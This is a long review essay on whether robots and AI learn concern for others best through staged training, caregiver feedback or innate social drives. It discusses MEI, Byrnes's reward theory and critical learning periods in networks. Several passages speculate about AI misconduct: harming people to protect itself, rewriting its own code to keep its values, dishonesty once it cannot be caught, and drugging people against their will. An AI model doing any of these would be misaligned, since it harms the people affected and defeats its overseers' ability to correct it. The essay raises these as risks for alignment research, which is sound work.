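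Some of the evidence in Asada's review seems to weaken the third premise. Patients with damage to one part of the frontal lobe have trouble with cognitive empathy, while patients with damage to another part have trouble with affective empathy. If adults can lose one and keep the other, then adults don't need to share a feeling to know that someone has it. Children might still need to share feelings to learn to recognize them. Asada also notes that the deeper regions of the brain develop before the cortex. The human order may therefore partly reflect which parts are ready first, whereas an engineer can have every part of a robot ready from the start. Experiments would have to show whether the order of training has a lasting effect on a neural network.

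### Knowing one's own states first

Another argument is that an agent cannot recognise distress in others without some idea of what distress is, and the only distress it has direct access to is its own. On this view, the agent should begin with states that are good or bad for itself, learn which outward signs accompany them, and then look for the same signs in other people.

Infants can't see their own faces, so an infant that feels miserable has no obvious way to discover that misery goes with a turned-down mouth. Developmental psychologists suggest that parents help by imitating and exaggerating the infant's expressions, so that it sees its own feeling on someone else's face. Asada describes a robot he built with Watanabe and Ogino in 2007 to model this. The robot had an internal emotional state that changed with events and showed on its face. A caregiver mirrored the robot's expression,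 and the robot learned to associate the caregiver's expression with the state it was in at the time. Afterwards, it responded to a person's expression by moving into the corresponding state and showing it.

Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno did something similar with voices in *Developing Robot Emotions through Interaction with Caregivers*. Their robot, MEI ("multimodal emotional intelligence"), is the one from the first section that learned from human caregivers. They gave it two basic bodily conditions, distress (when its battery was low or its motors were too hot) and flourishing (when everything was in order). People talked to it in motherese, the high-pitched, sing-song speech that adults use with babies. MEI moved and vocalised in time with them while it built statistical models of how the voices sounded when it was in each condition. It described every sound or movement by its speed,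 intensity, irregularity and extent. Sadness, for example, tends to be slow and faint whether a person is speaking or walking.

The training used comforting and approving speech, the first kinds that infants hear, at about three and six months. MEI then linked new happy voices to flourishing 90 per cent of the time and new sad voices to distress 84 per cent of the time, when guessing between the two conditions would be right about 50 per cent of the time. When the training included the speech adults use to get a baby's attention, MEI could also recognise fear in adult voices without having been trained on frightened adults. Lim and Okuno (2014) report in *The MEI Robot* that, because MEI used the same four features for sound and movement, a model trained only on voices could recognise happiness, sadness and fear in the way people walked. People who watched the robot speak, gesture and walk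 could reliably tell when it was expressing happiness or sadness.

These results support the claim that a robot can learn to read adults through its own bodily states, but they don't show that it has to. An ordinary classifier can learn to detect sad voices from labelled recordings without any bodily state such as a battery level, and the experiments did not compare MEI with one. They also did not vary the order of training. Comfort comes before approval in an infant's life, but a fair test of staging would have to give another robot the same speech in a different order, or mixed together. The researchers measured what MEI recognised and expressed, but gave it no task that involved helping anyone.

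Caregivers strongly influenced MEI, but not as a second source of reward, because it didn't choose actions to earn their approval. According to Lim's account of the work in Robohub, *Robots grow up* (2016), if caregivers responded to a robot's distress by speaking slowly and sorrowfully, saying "poor robot", it learned to express distress with slow speech and movements. If they scolded it, it later expressed distress in the fast, intense manner that people associate with anger. Since MEI used the same associations to understand others, a scolded robot would presumably also mistake an angry visitor for a suffering one and overlook someone crying quietly. This comparison does have a control, but it varies how the caregiver treats the robot, so it doesn't test the effect of stages.

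In another robot experiment in Asada's review, by Takahashi and colleagues, an observer had learned a value function from its own behaviour. It used this function to estimate how the value of the situation changed for a demonstrator, and so recognised what the demonstrator was doing without needing to follow the exact path of the movement. Learning to act and learning to recognise others' actions sped each other up. The result supports the idea that agents can understand others through what they have learned about themselves. It also suggests that the two kinds of learning may go better together than if an agent finishes its own development before attending to others.

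The most ambitious claim about an agent's own states, made by Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues in *Science Robotics* (2023), is that artificial agents must be vulnerable themselves if they are to avoid sociopathic behaviour. They argue that work on artificial empathy encourages such behaviour because it has concentrated on knowing what people feel and performing suitable responses, and has neglected feeling. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, a co-author, had earlier set out how to build robots with a sense of personal vulnerability. USC Dornsife, his college at the University of Southern California, adds that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, while an AI system has no pain or fear of death to restrain it.

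That addition confuses fear of repercussions with caring about others. Fear can restrain a sociopath, but it does not make him care about anyone, and it stops working when he expects to get away with something. The simulations that Kingson Man, another co-author, ran with Yoshida are the closest experimental test of the proposal, and they show the same gap. All of their agents were vulnerable, since running out of energy was bad for them, but only the coupled ones learned to share. The agents were also vulnerable from the first step of training, so vulnerability does not require a staged upbringing. Christov-Moore and colleagues made a proposal but did not train a system, so there is no experiment to check for an unstaged control.

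Vulnerability also brings dangers, which Lim and Yalçin take seriously even though Lim built MEI. If a robot really could suffer, making it suffer so that it understands people would be morally dubious. An agent driven to reduce its own pain would also have something like a survival instinct. It might try to remove the sources of its pain, which could include the people who came to it for sympathy.

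Even if all goes well, an agent that learns about others from its own case will best understand the needs it shares with them. A robot may learn something about hunger from running low on battery, but it's hard to think of a motor fault that would help it understand bereavement.

### Feedback from a caregiver

Suppose the household robot has brought the woman an ice pack, and she pushes it away. Perhaps the pack was too cold, or she wanted her phone, or she is embarrassed and wants to be alone. The argument from caregiving starts with cases like this. The right response depends on the person and the moment, and no formula written in advance can cover every case. A caregiver who is present can see what went wrong, show the robot something better, and make the task easier or harder to suit what the robot has already learned. The caregiver therefore gives the robot information that it does not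 get from a fixed reward.

In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) review an experiment in which a simulated infant had to show its caregiver which object it meant by pointing. One caregiver accepted vague pointing at first and became less tolerant after every success. Another was strict from the beginning. The infant learned faster with the caregiver who started out tolerant.

An example with invented numbers shows why. An infant at first points at random within 90 degrees to either side of the target. A strict caregiver who accepts errors of up to 5 degrees will understand one attempt in 18, while a tolerant caregiver who accepts errors of up to 45 degrees will understand one in two. If the tolerant caregiver reduces her tolerance by 5 degrees after each success, she will be as strict as the other after eight successes. An infant that learned nothing along the way would need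 about 33 attempts to achieve those eight successes, compared with 144 with the strict caregiver. An infant that does learn has far more early successes to learn from with the tolerant caregiver.

This experiment comes closest to testing staging because it includes a learner that faced the full difficulty from the start, but it still isn't a fair comparison in the sense of the first section. In the wider setup that Cohen and colleagues describe, the infant gets the object it wants when the caregiver understands it, so she controls its reward. Lowering her tolerance therefore changes which attempts earn the reward, as well as the order in which the infant meets easy and hard versions of the task. A fixed reward formula that gives partial credit for near misses might provide much of the same benefit. Faster learning also doesn't show that what the infant learned will last, or that the strict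 caregiver's infant would never have learned it.

The experiment also measured pointing, which the infant used to get things for itself. Two other studies in the same review have a similar focus. In one, a robot's language learning depended on whether its caregiver replied promptly and in a way that related to what the robot had just done. In the other, the robot gave different feedback depending on which of its needs an object had satisfied, such as hunger after a cookie, and learned language faster than in a control condition without this feedback. Both studies suggest that exchanges with a responsive partner carry more information than a score alone would. Neither tested whether the robot did anything for the partner.

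A more general weakness in the argument is that engineers can give a robot feedback from people without raising it in stages. They could train the robot on everything at once and have people judge its responses throughout, or have people judge a large sample and train a second network to predict their judgements. The fact that a fixed formula cannot anticipate everything is therefore a reason to keep people involved, but it is a reason for staging only if the caregiver must adjust the difficulty as the robot learns. So far, the evidence for that concerns the speed of learning. A robot whose reward depends on a caregiver's reactions might also learn to please her instead of helping her.

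### Varied company and wider concern

The last argument is that a robot should extend its concern to people it has never met if it learns that concern from many people in many kinds of trouble. A robot that learns from one person can tie its concern to incidental traits, such as that person's pitch of voice or way of crying. When it meets many people, those traits stop being useful and it has to rely on what the cases have in common. Asada's version of this is the stage at which a child learns to move from one partner to another, because the first has left or the second has caught its attention.

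Differences between human cultures offer some support for the first step. Lim's Robohub article cites a study in which Asian Canadians preferred smiles of 20 to 60 per cent intensity, while European Canadians preferred smiles of 80 to 100 per cent. Lim also notes that people find it harder to identify emotions in the faces and voices of other cultures. A robot with a single caregiver would probably have the same trouble with people in another household. MEI's success with adult fear and with walking shows that a robot can apply what it learns from a narrow range of speech to other signals. But this success was limited to recognising more emotions in more forms and did not extend to helping anyone.

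The argument also supports variety more than it supports stages. A robot that trains in thousands of simulated homes from the first day meets more kinds of people than one that spends its early months with a single patient caregiver. Those who prefer the caregiver have to show that a narrow beginning makes later variety more useful. Asada's own sequence gives some reason to fear the opposite, since wider social experience also teaches an agent to divide people into its own group and rivals. Robots have at least one advantage over children. Lim and Yalçin point out that robots can build on one another's learning, for instance when engineers continue training from a saved copy. One careful upbringing might then serve many robots, each of which could go on to meet different people, but any prejudice from that upbringing would spread just as widely.

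Simulation could make it easier to find out which effect is stronger, and roboticists have started to build the tools. In *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) added a mother to an existing infant simulation after finding that most such simulations had no caregiver. An actor wearing 43 motion-capture markers held and stroked a newborn-sized doll in eight scenes, each lasting no more than about 40 seconds. The researchers then used her recorded movements to animate the simulated mother. The simulated infant has roughly 3,000 touch sensors, and the program records whether each touch came from the mother, the infant itself or the surroundings. To check the results, the researchers covered the actor's upper body in paint and looked at where it rubbed off on the doll. The simulator detected most of the touched areas but largely missed touches to the head.

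The simulated infant is passive and learns nothing, so the work provides no evidence about empathy. But it allows a kind of comparison that the robot experiments lacked. Vaculinova and Hoffmann replayed the same scenes with a newborn's body and a two-month-old's. In several holds, the larger infant received a greater share of its touches on the torso and a smaller share on the legs. Researchers could similarly give two simulated infants that can learn the same experiences in different orders, with the same reward for both, and later test which one helps a partner in need.

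However, caregiver scaffolding depends on responding to the infant, which a recording can't do. Once the caregiver adjusts to what each infant does, the two infants no longer have the same experiences. Researchers could record all of one infant's experiences with a responsive caregiver and play them to the other in shuffled order, but the second infant would then get replies to things it had never done.

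## The case for innate social drives combined with experience

Many children grow up to care about other people, although no engineer designed a reward function or curriculum for them. Some AI researchers think machines might do the same if they started with whatever a newborn starts with. Their view depends on the compact-value-generator hypothesis, the claim that a small set of innate drives, working through learning, produces most human values. The generator consists of these drives and the brain's rules for learning. It is compact if it can be described in far less detail than everything an adult cares about.

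A household robot designed this way would start with something like a baby's interest in faces, and with discomfort at other people's distress. It would have to learn from experience what a sprained wrist is, why people hide pain, and when a neighbour would rather be left alone.

### Why genes cannot contain finished values

Suppose a woman values loyalty to her friends. To reward loyalty directly, her genes would have to build a circuit that detects when she is thinking about a loyal act. But she formed her concept of a friend over years of experience, and the neurons that represent it are probably different from those in her sister's brain. Her genes were fixed before she had any concepts, so they could not have wired a detector to the right neurons.

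*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* uses the thought of death to make this argument. It compares genes to the engineers of a neural network, who choose the training algorithm and the data. Those choices indirectly determine every concept the network learns, but they don't let the engineers tell when the network is representing a tree. The essay concludes that genes cannot make people care about others by detecting thoughts of helping a friend and rewarding them.

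Genes can specify cruder features, such as a circuit that responds to face-like patterns, a signal that makes food rewarding to a hungry animal, or the speed at which a brain region learns. On this view, adult values have to come from these features acting on experience.

The argument is persuasive, but it does not show that the drives are few, since genes might specify hundreds of them. It also depends on the cortex starting life without concepts. Many evolutionary psychologists reject this and think that much of the mind's machinery is innate and that learning mostly adjusts it. Steven Byrnes, who defends the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, mentions a study in which baby chicks behaved as if hidden objects still existed. The chicks had met no other animals and had lived in surroundings where that assumption did not help them predict anything. So at least some useful expectations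 seem to be innate, although this one is much simpler than loyalty.

### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed this view in the most detail. In *Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem learns from scratch, like a neural network that starts with random settings. He thinks it makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genetically specified circuits produce reflexes and rewards.

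In the first section's terms, the steering part contains the reward function, and the learning part contains the value function. Byrnes calls the built-in sources of reward "innate drives", such as finding food rewarding when hungry, and the goals people learn from them "desires", such as wanting world peace. He thinks humans have dozens of innate drives, so his generator is compact only compared with adult values.

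The steering part has no concept of a friend who has lost her job, yet news of it can make a person miserable. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that small learning circuits, which he calls short-term predictors, connect learned concepts to innate reactions. He explains them with spiders:

1. A crude innate circuit in the brainstem responds to something small that skitters, and the person becomes tense.
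2. A predictor receives signals from the cortex and learns to forecast this reaction. What the brainstem actually does serves as the correct answer.
3. With practice, the word "spider" or the thought of a dark corner of the basement is enough to set off the forecast.
4. The forecast can itself trigger the reaction, so a person who hears that there is a spider behind her becomes tense before she sees it.

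*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why the forecast has to affect the reward as well as the learned values. If the brain punished people only for seeing a spider, they could end the punishment by closing their eyes, and they would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Byrnes thinks the same mechanism makes a friend's misery unpleasant even when the friend is far away, but with an innate detector for other people instead of spiders.

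### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes sorts the rewards that people get from someone else's feelings by whether their brain currently classes that person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone admired | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure is pleasant and their suffering unpleasant | Approval Reward: it is pleasant when they like or admire one, and unpleasant when they don't |
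| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is pleasant | Provocation Reward: it is pleasant to pick a fight with them |

He suspects that a single circuit produces all of them. It would respond most strongly during moments like eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. An agent that finds a friend's pleasure rewarding would therefore get much of its reward when the friend is pleased with it, and would come to want to be liked.

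Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to help someone who is suffering, but also a reason to look away, because either one stops the unpleasant feeling. Byrnes thinks people often help anyway partly because of Approval Reward, which makes them enjoy imagining themselves as someone others would admire for their compassion. Approval Reward would also explain why people who relieve someone's suffering tend to feel better afterward than they did before they noticed it, since relief alone would only return them to how they felt before.

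The two rewards can also conflict. Sympathy Reward by itself would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against her wishes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that a very powerful AI with only this motive might put everyone on heroin drips. Approval Reward restrains such impulses by leading people to take pride in being honest and respecting what others want.

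The robot in the first section lost the habit of fetching blankets when the praise stopped. Byrnes agrees that learned desires fade in this way, but he thinks people can get Approval Reward from approval they only imagine, even that of Jesus or a cartoon character. Imagined approval could therefore keep a child kind when nobody is watching, but it would not reward a robot that lacks this drive.

Sympathy Reward is close to a fixed empathy reward, because the basic rule is innate and the reward rises with a friend's apparent welfare. However, learned predictors affect when it occurs, so a sarcastic remark about a friend might upset an adult and mean nothing to a toddler. The reward also changes sign when the brain classes someone as an enemy. Byrnes would leave Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward out of an AI. Although he traces all the rewards to one circuit, he thinks designers could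 separate compassion from spite, with some side effects. Asada's model gives less reason to expect such a separation, because it makes sympathy and schadenfreude depend on the same control over one's own feelings.

These rewards are a proposal, not established neuroscience. Byrnes says he is very confident about the two-part division and the short-term predictors, but he calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk describes his theory as "far from validated in its details". It cites mouse studies that found hypothalamic circuits involved in loneliness and in mating, and reports that an unexpectedly large share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This distribution would make sense if evolution had put detailed instructions there, but it also suggests that the instructions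 may be long, in which case the generator may not be compact. None of this work identifies a circuit for Sympathy Reward in people.

### Why a loving family is not enough

In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, the AI researcher David Jilk proposes giving an AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do) a human-like mind and raising it like a child, "in a caring and supportive environment". Jilk admits that nobody knows exactly how children become moral, but argues that people know far more about that than about how an entirely alien mind would develop.

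Byrnes replies to such proposals by pointing out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees at home, some with affection and firm boundaries from birth, and that the stories often end with someone losing a limb. He adds that a rock raised in a loving family does not acquire human values either. The effect of an upbringing depends on the innate nature of what is being raised.

A chimpanzee differs from a child in both its drives and its ability to learn, so its failure to become a considerate housemate doesn't show which of the two it lacked. Dogs make a better comparison because they are closely related to wolves and no better at moral reasoning, yet they usually do well in the same homes. This suggests that inherited temperament matters a great deal, although dogs and wolves may also differ in what they can learn from people.

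Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued earlier that children often respond to kind parents by becoming kind because evolution gave them brains that respond in this way. An AI would do the same only if someone designed it to. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would keep that goal even if loving parents raised it. He says that neglect, likewise, would not make an AI sullen unless its designers had somehow built in the resentment. He thinks it would be easier to program an AI to be nice unconditionally than to make its niceness depend on its upbringing, so programmers who can't manage unconditional niceness certainly can't manage the conditional kind.

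Yudkowsky accepts that an AI's experiences will affect what it becomes, but says its design determines how. His claim about which is easier is more doubtful. Programmers who can't state what niceness is might still build a system that learns it from people, just as they can build a system that recognises cats without being able to define a cat. Byrnes's own programme depends on something like this being possible. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that designers have to choose how an AI responds to its upbringing, but leaves open how much the upbringing matters.

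Most developmental roboticists expect a robot to need some built-in features for an upbringing to work. MEI, for example, started with bodily states of its own, but it had no built-in reason to care how someone else feels. The proposed social drives would provide one.

Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly had already addressed this gap in a 2017 paper. They suggested that drives which promote social interaction may be essential to developing intelligence, and could also help make the resulting system friendly. According to Byrnes, they would first work out how human social instincts operate and install them in the AI, and only then raise it in a loving family. Byrnes agrees with the first step, and summarises his own proposal as suitable social instincts plus suitable life experience.

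### How much childhood matters

Byrnes starts by arguing that designers should mostly disregard an AI's childhood if the AI will keep learning long afterwards. Parents can often shape how children behave at home, but children who have lived for years in a distant city tend to settle into whatever suits them there, even if their parents disapprove. Similarly, designers can choose where an AI grows up, but they can't control the world it later works in.

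He then qualifies this considerably. People from very different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and extreme conditions can do great harm, as they did to children who grew up without human company or in Romania's orphanages. Differences that come from childhood might fade if people had unlimited time and got to know many cultures, but nobody has unlimited time. An AI might do something irreversible soon after it leaves its first environment. It might also rewrite its own code to keep the desires it has at that point, which is harder for a person. An AI's childhood could also be much stranger than any human one. Byrnes therefore thinks designers should plan an AI's childhood carefully.

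He thinks it is too early to say what that childhood should be like, but speculates that a loving human family would probably work once the instincts were in place. He doubts that such a family is necessary, practical or the best option. He worries that raising an AI at human speed would take too long. He estimates that silicon chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its computations in parallel, an AI could think 1,000 times faster than a person and live through 20 years of experience in a week. If its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of real-time conversation with people, that would add about 30 weeks. Teams that skipped the conversation would finish much sooner, especially since designers usually need many attempts. Several copies of the AI could reduce the delay by talking to different people at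 once and pooling what they learned.

Byrnes would rather have the AI learn mostly by watching people. It could watch videos at high speed, and its designers could label which characters deserve admiration. He cites anthropological work suggesting that in most societies adults seldom teach important skills deliberately, and that children learn much of what they need by watching. One reader objected that babies learn much better from interacting with people than from watching them. If that also holds for machines, conversations with people may be worth the extra time they take.

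A teenager may admire a violent classmate more than his mother, and she can't directly change that. Designers might be able to decide whom an AI admires by labelling the characters. But they would then be responsible for choosing its role models, and a bad choice could affect everything the AI learned from them.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If concern for others comes mostly from innate social drives and ordinary experience, no training schedule should produce lasting concern in an agent that has no social drives and no other built-in reason to care. Byrnes says roughly this. Researchers could refute it by training an agent in stages, rewarding it only for meeting its own needs, and showing that it still helps others when it has to give something up and gets nothing in return.

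Ordinary differences in upbringing should also matter little in the long run, which is the claim Byrnes starts from. The update rule from the first section shows why. Suppose two robots have the same drives, but one leaves its first home with a value of 0.9 for comforting people and the other with a value of 0.1. In the world they enter, comforting someone brings a reward of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, each act of comforting moves a robot's value a tenth of the way toward 0.5. The gap between the robots shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.28 after each has comforted people ten times, and to 0.004 after fifty.

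The calculation assumes that both robots keep comforting people. But the robot with the lower value may prefer mopping and never learn that comforting someone would have been worth more. *What’s the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain’s Reward System?* goes further and argues that learned values tend to last because they lead people to avoid experiences that might change them. It suggests that this is why people are wary of having their brains' reward circuits stimulated directly, although nothing would be more rewarding. If the essay is right, early experience could have lasting effects without any critical period.

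Severe deprivation should do harm, because the generator needs experience as well as drives. Byrnes mentions such cases, but the explanation here is an inference from his theory. If a child rarely interacts with anyone, the short-term predictors have little to learn from, so a friend's troubles may never come to trigger Sympathy Reward. If lack of experience were the only problem, the child should catch up after enough time in a good home. Lasting damage would suggest that the generator also limits when some things can be learned. Twin studies and studies of children adopted from institutions provide evidence on both points.

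Another inference is that development can have stages even when the reward never changes. Suppose a robot has a fixed drive that makes people's suffering unpleasant to it. At first it may recognise suffering only when someone cries, so it tries to stop the crying. Once it has learned what an injury is, it fetches an ice pack for someone who is hurt but not crying. Later, it may learn that people sometimes say they are fine when they aren't. Each concept builds on earlier ones, so an observer would see orderly stages even though nobody had scheduled them.

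Asterisk describes a model of infant vision that works in this way. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed in 2012 that infants have an innate cue for detecting when one thing moves another, which picks out hands because hands often move objects. Infants also have an innate tendency to notice faces. Since people usually look toward what their hands are doing, infants can then learn to tell where someone is looking. The innate cues stay the same, but infants have to learn to recognize hands before they can learn to follow gaze. The model concerns vision, not empathy, but it shows that stages in children are weak evidence that engineers should impose stages on a robot.

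### Staging could be part of the generator

Supporters of a fixed reward may welcome the prediction that schedules don't work without drives, and supporters of staging may welcome the point that the drives need experience. The hypothesis doesn't settle their dispute, because the generator could contain its own schedule.

Byrnes's theory already lets innate circuits switch learning on and off over short periods. Suppose a woman is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. If her brain linked the alarm to the daydream, she would become afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the steering part prevents this by pulling her attention to the spider. In a simplified version, the relevant predictor also learns only while she is attending to what she sees, not while she is imagining or remembering.

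Songbirds offer some evidence for this kind of control. According to Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to or further from the memorised version. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the song doesn't change.

If innate circuits can change the rate of learning from one moment to the next, they might also change it over years, though neither the spider nor the songbird example establishes this. Such a rule could be as short as one line, like the first section's recipe for a critical period, which cuts the step size for face-reading after a certain date. Genes could also delay a drive until the child has learned the concepts it depends on. So a small generator would not be evidence against staging.

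Engineers who copied the human drives but left out a timetable of this kind might therefore get adult agents that differ from human adults. A timetable inside the agent also differs from a curriculum that someone else imposes, because the agent could live among people from its first day, as children do, and still learn some things before others.

### Objections and replies

An AI with an exact copy of human drives would still live a very different life from a human. It may have no human body, may think much faster than the people around it, and could become far more powerful than them. Byrnes accepts this objection and says designers should not slavishly copy human instincts. If an AI resembled humans in every respect, its designers could predict its behaviour by looking at people. Since it won't, they will need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral attitudes. Byrnes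 says no one has written this theory yet.

Byrnes worries about power in particular, and he argues both sides in his notes. The pessimistic argument is that people are honest partly because they can imagine getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI clever enough never to be caught might lose that restraint, just as people with unchecked power over others often behave badly. The optimistic argument is that people also act from pride in their own character, which doesn't depend on getting caught. Byrnes's example is Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving leader, who he says stayed fairly sane and humble through decades of power. If human kindness does need occasional contact with people who can object, designers might find out why and remove the need, though the pessimist doubts that they could. A single politician is weak evidence for the optimist, especially since Lee's power, as Byrnes notes,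 was not absolute.

A different objection is that culture supplies most of what people value. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn largely from language as webs of association in the cortex. Low-level rewards help connect these concepts to behaviour. On this account, a drive may help explain why someone acts on the idea of justice, but the idea itself came from other people. Others suggest that children may absorb kindness from their surroundings as a default assumption, without any reward.

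Byrnes doesn't think kindness could be a default of that sort. People in every culture have realized that they could be mean or dishonest, he argues, so being kind is a choice, and people choose according to what they want. He also argues that culture influences people through their drives. For example, children who admire the skateboarders at school start to find skateboarding attractive because they have an innate wish to be liked by those they admire. The language-model agents described earlier provide some support for his view, since they often failed to behave morally when doing so went against their interests.

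But his reply leaves a lot to culture. If children take their values from the people they admire, the same drives will produce a pacifist in one community and a warrior in another. The hypothesis that innate drives produce most human values is much more plausible as an account of why people care about anything social than of what they end up caring about. An engineer who installed Approval Reward in a robot would still have to ask whose approval it will seek, which would depend largely on its upbringing.

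The most immediate obstacle is that nobody understands the drives well enough to program them. Byrnes acknowledges this, but hopes that understanding perhaps 20 per cent of the circuitry would explain 80 per cent of human social behaviour. A reader of Jilk's essay objected that an AI very close to the human mind, but not quite the same, could be dangerous. It might resemble someone with paranoid delusions and could produce conspiracy theories millions of times faster than any person. Institutions can remove an unstable colleague, but they might not be able to remove a powerful AI. Byrnes thinks that testing an AI in isolation and examining its internal workings would help catch such errors, but doubts that this would be enough.

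The programme may also be unnecessary. Byrnes designed it for future AI that learns continuously and works much as the brain does, and he doubts that language models will lead to fully general AI. Asterisk points out that many researchers disagree. If they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has much less to offer AI safety.

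## Does the order of training leave lasting effects?

Training in stages can make a robot's kindness more robust only if early training has effects that later training doesn't erase. Suppose two household robots have the same empathy reward and the same lessons, but one gets the lessons in a planned order and the other gets them shuffled. If both behave the same way after enough practice, the planned order has at most saved some time. A lasting difference would favor staging only if the robot taught in the planned order treated people better.

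Researchers have found that early training can have lasting effects on neural networks, though nearly all of these effects are harmful. They have also found many cases in which the order of training hardly matters.

### Networks that never recover from a bad start

The best-known example comes from image recognition. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. To imitate a childhood cataract, they shrank each picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training pictures), they switched to sharp pictures and trained for another 160 epochs. Every network therefore got as much training on sharp pictures as a control trained only on sharp ones.

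If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its error rate was up to three times the control's. Achille and colleagues also blurred the pictures for just 40 epochs, starting at different times. The blur did the most harm at around epoch 30, when a normally trained network is improving quickly, and little or none later. Nobody had programmed this critical period, and it appeared even when the learning rate stayed constant.

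The kind of early experience mattered too. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels soon recovered. Those that began with random noise ended up worse than the control but better than those that began with blur. Achille and colleagues explain that blur did more harm because blurred pictures train the network as if fine detail didn't exist, while noise carries no information about real pictures.

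They traced the effect to changes inside the network by estimating its Fisher information, which measures how much the outputs would change if the connections changed slightly. This rose steeply early in training and then fell while accuracy kept rising slowly, and the network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. In networks trained on blurred pictures, most of the Fisher information was in the top layer. If sharp pictures arrived early, it shifted to the middle layers, where fine detail is useful, but the network lost the ability to make this shift later in training.

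*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports similar damage in networks with two sensors, one of which was blurred at first. The longer the blur lasted, the worse the network performed, even after 180 epochs with both sensors working. The damage was greater in deeper networks. A household robot with a faulty microphone in its first months might likewise never learn to use sound well.

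The results with scrambled labels suggest that early training may not make kindness permanent. Learning that a crying face calls for help is arguably more like learning a label than like learning to see. If so, a robot could easily unlearn early kindness as well as early indifference to crying. This is only an analogy, since these networks had no values to lose.

### Early experience in reinforcement learning

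The household robot learns by reinforcement, where early mistakes can compound because a bad policy also collects bad experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied how such agents tend to overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. They let a simulated four-legged runner collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. It had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

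Engineers wouldn't train a robot that way, but an agent trained in a milder version, with nine updates per step, also performed poorly. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to an untrained copy of the same agent, the copy learned quickly, so the experience was good enough but the original network could no longer learn from it.

Their remedy was to reset the last few layers of the network to random values from time to time while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated movement tasks, this raised one algorithm's typical score from 569 to 762. With another algorithm, they reset the whole network, raising the score from 501 to 656, but a simulated cheetah that was already running well gained almost nothing. Using this remedy on a carefully trained robot would erase some or all of what its training had left in the network, although the robot could relearn some of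 it from its stored experience.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that the primacy bias may be a case of loss of plasticity, a more general problem in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this loss by giving networks thousands of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks got up to 88 per cent of test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

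Another of Dohare and colleagues' experiments suggests that a robot that can't learn anything new may also lose its early kindness. They trained a simulated ant to walk on a surface that never changed. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every time. The ant had lost both its ability to learn and the walk it had already learned.

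Dohare and colleagues largely prevented these failures with continual backpropagation, which randomly resets the connections of a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. The loss of plasticity therefore comes from the usual training methods, which engineers can change.

### A critical period can preserve a defect

If the household robot has a critical period for reading faces and voices, and spends it with a caregiver who sobs loudly whenever she is hurt, it may learn that people in pain are loud, much as Achille and colleagues' network learned that pictures have no fine detail. Later years among people who go quiet when in pain would not fully correct this. The MEI robot, which learned an angry style of distress from caregivers who scolded it, would have kept that style for life if it had learned it during a critical period.

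If a robot's early lessons become fixed after a critical period, the bad ones last as well as the good ones. Engineers would have to get the early training right before they had seen how the grown robot behaves, and they couldn't correct their mistakes with more training. If the robot stays teachable, they can correct them, but anyone else who trains it can also change what it has learned.

The experiments so far show that the effects of bad early training can persist through good training later. They did not test whether the effects of good early training persist through bad training later, which the case for staging also requires.

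Early training can do lasting damage even after a network has forgotten what it learned. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained image networks on pictures with random labels, then trained them for much longer on mostly correctly labelled pictures. By the end, networks of every size did poorly on the early random labels. But small networks still did worse on the real task than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. In large networks, this gap nearly vanished. Harwani and Zheng suggest that large networks had enough spare units to learn the real task without reusing those that the early phase had shaped most.

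Harwani and Zheng found a lasting gap in language models too, at 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English, ended up worse at English than models that began with English. But the models that began with English also saw much more of it, so this isn't a fair test of order. Harwani and Zheng say each half was mostly long enough for learning to level off, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also gave the larger models more data, so even the largest had little spare capacity.

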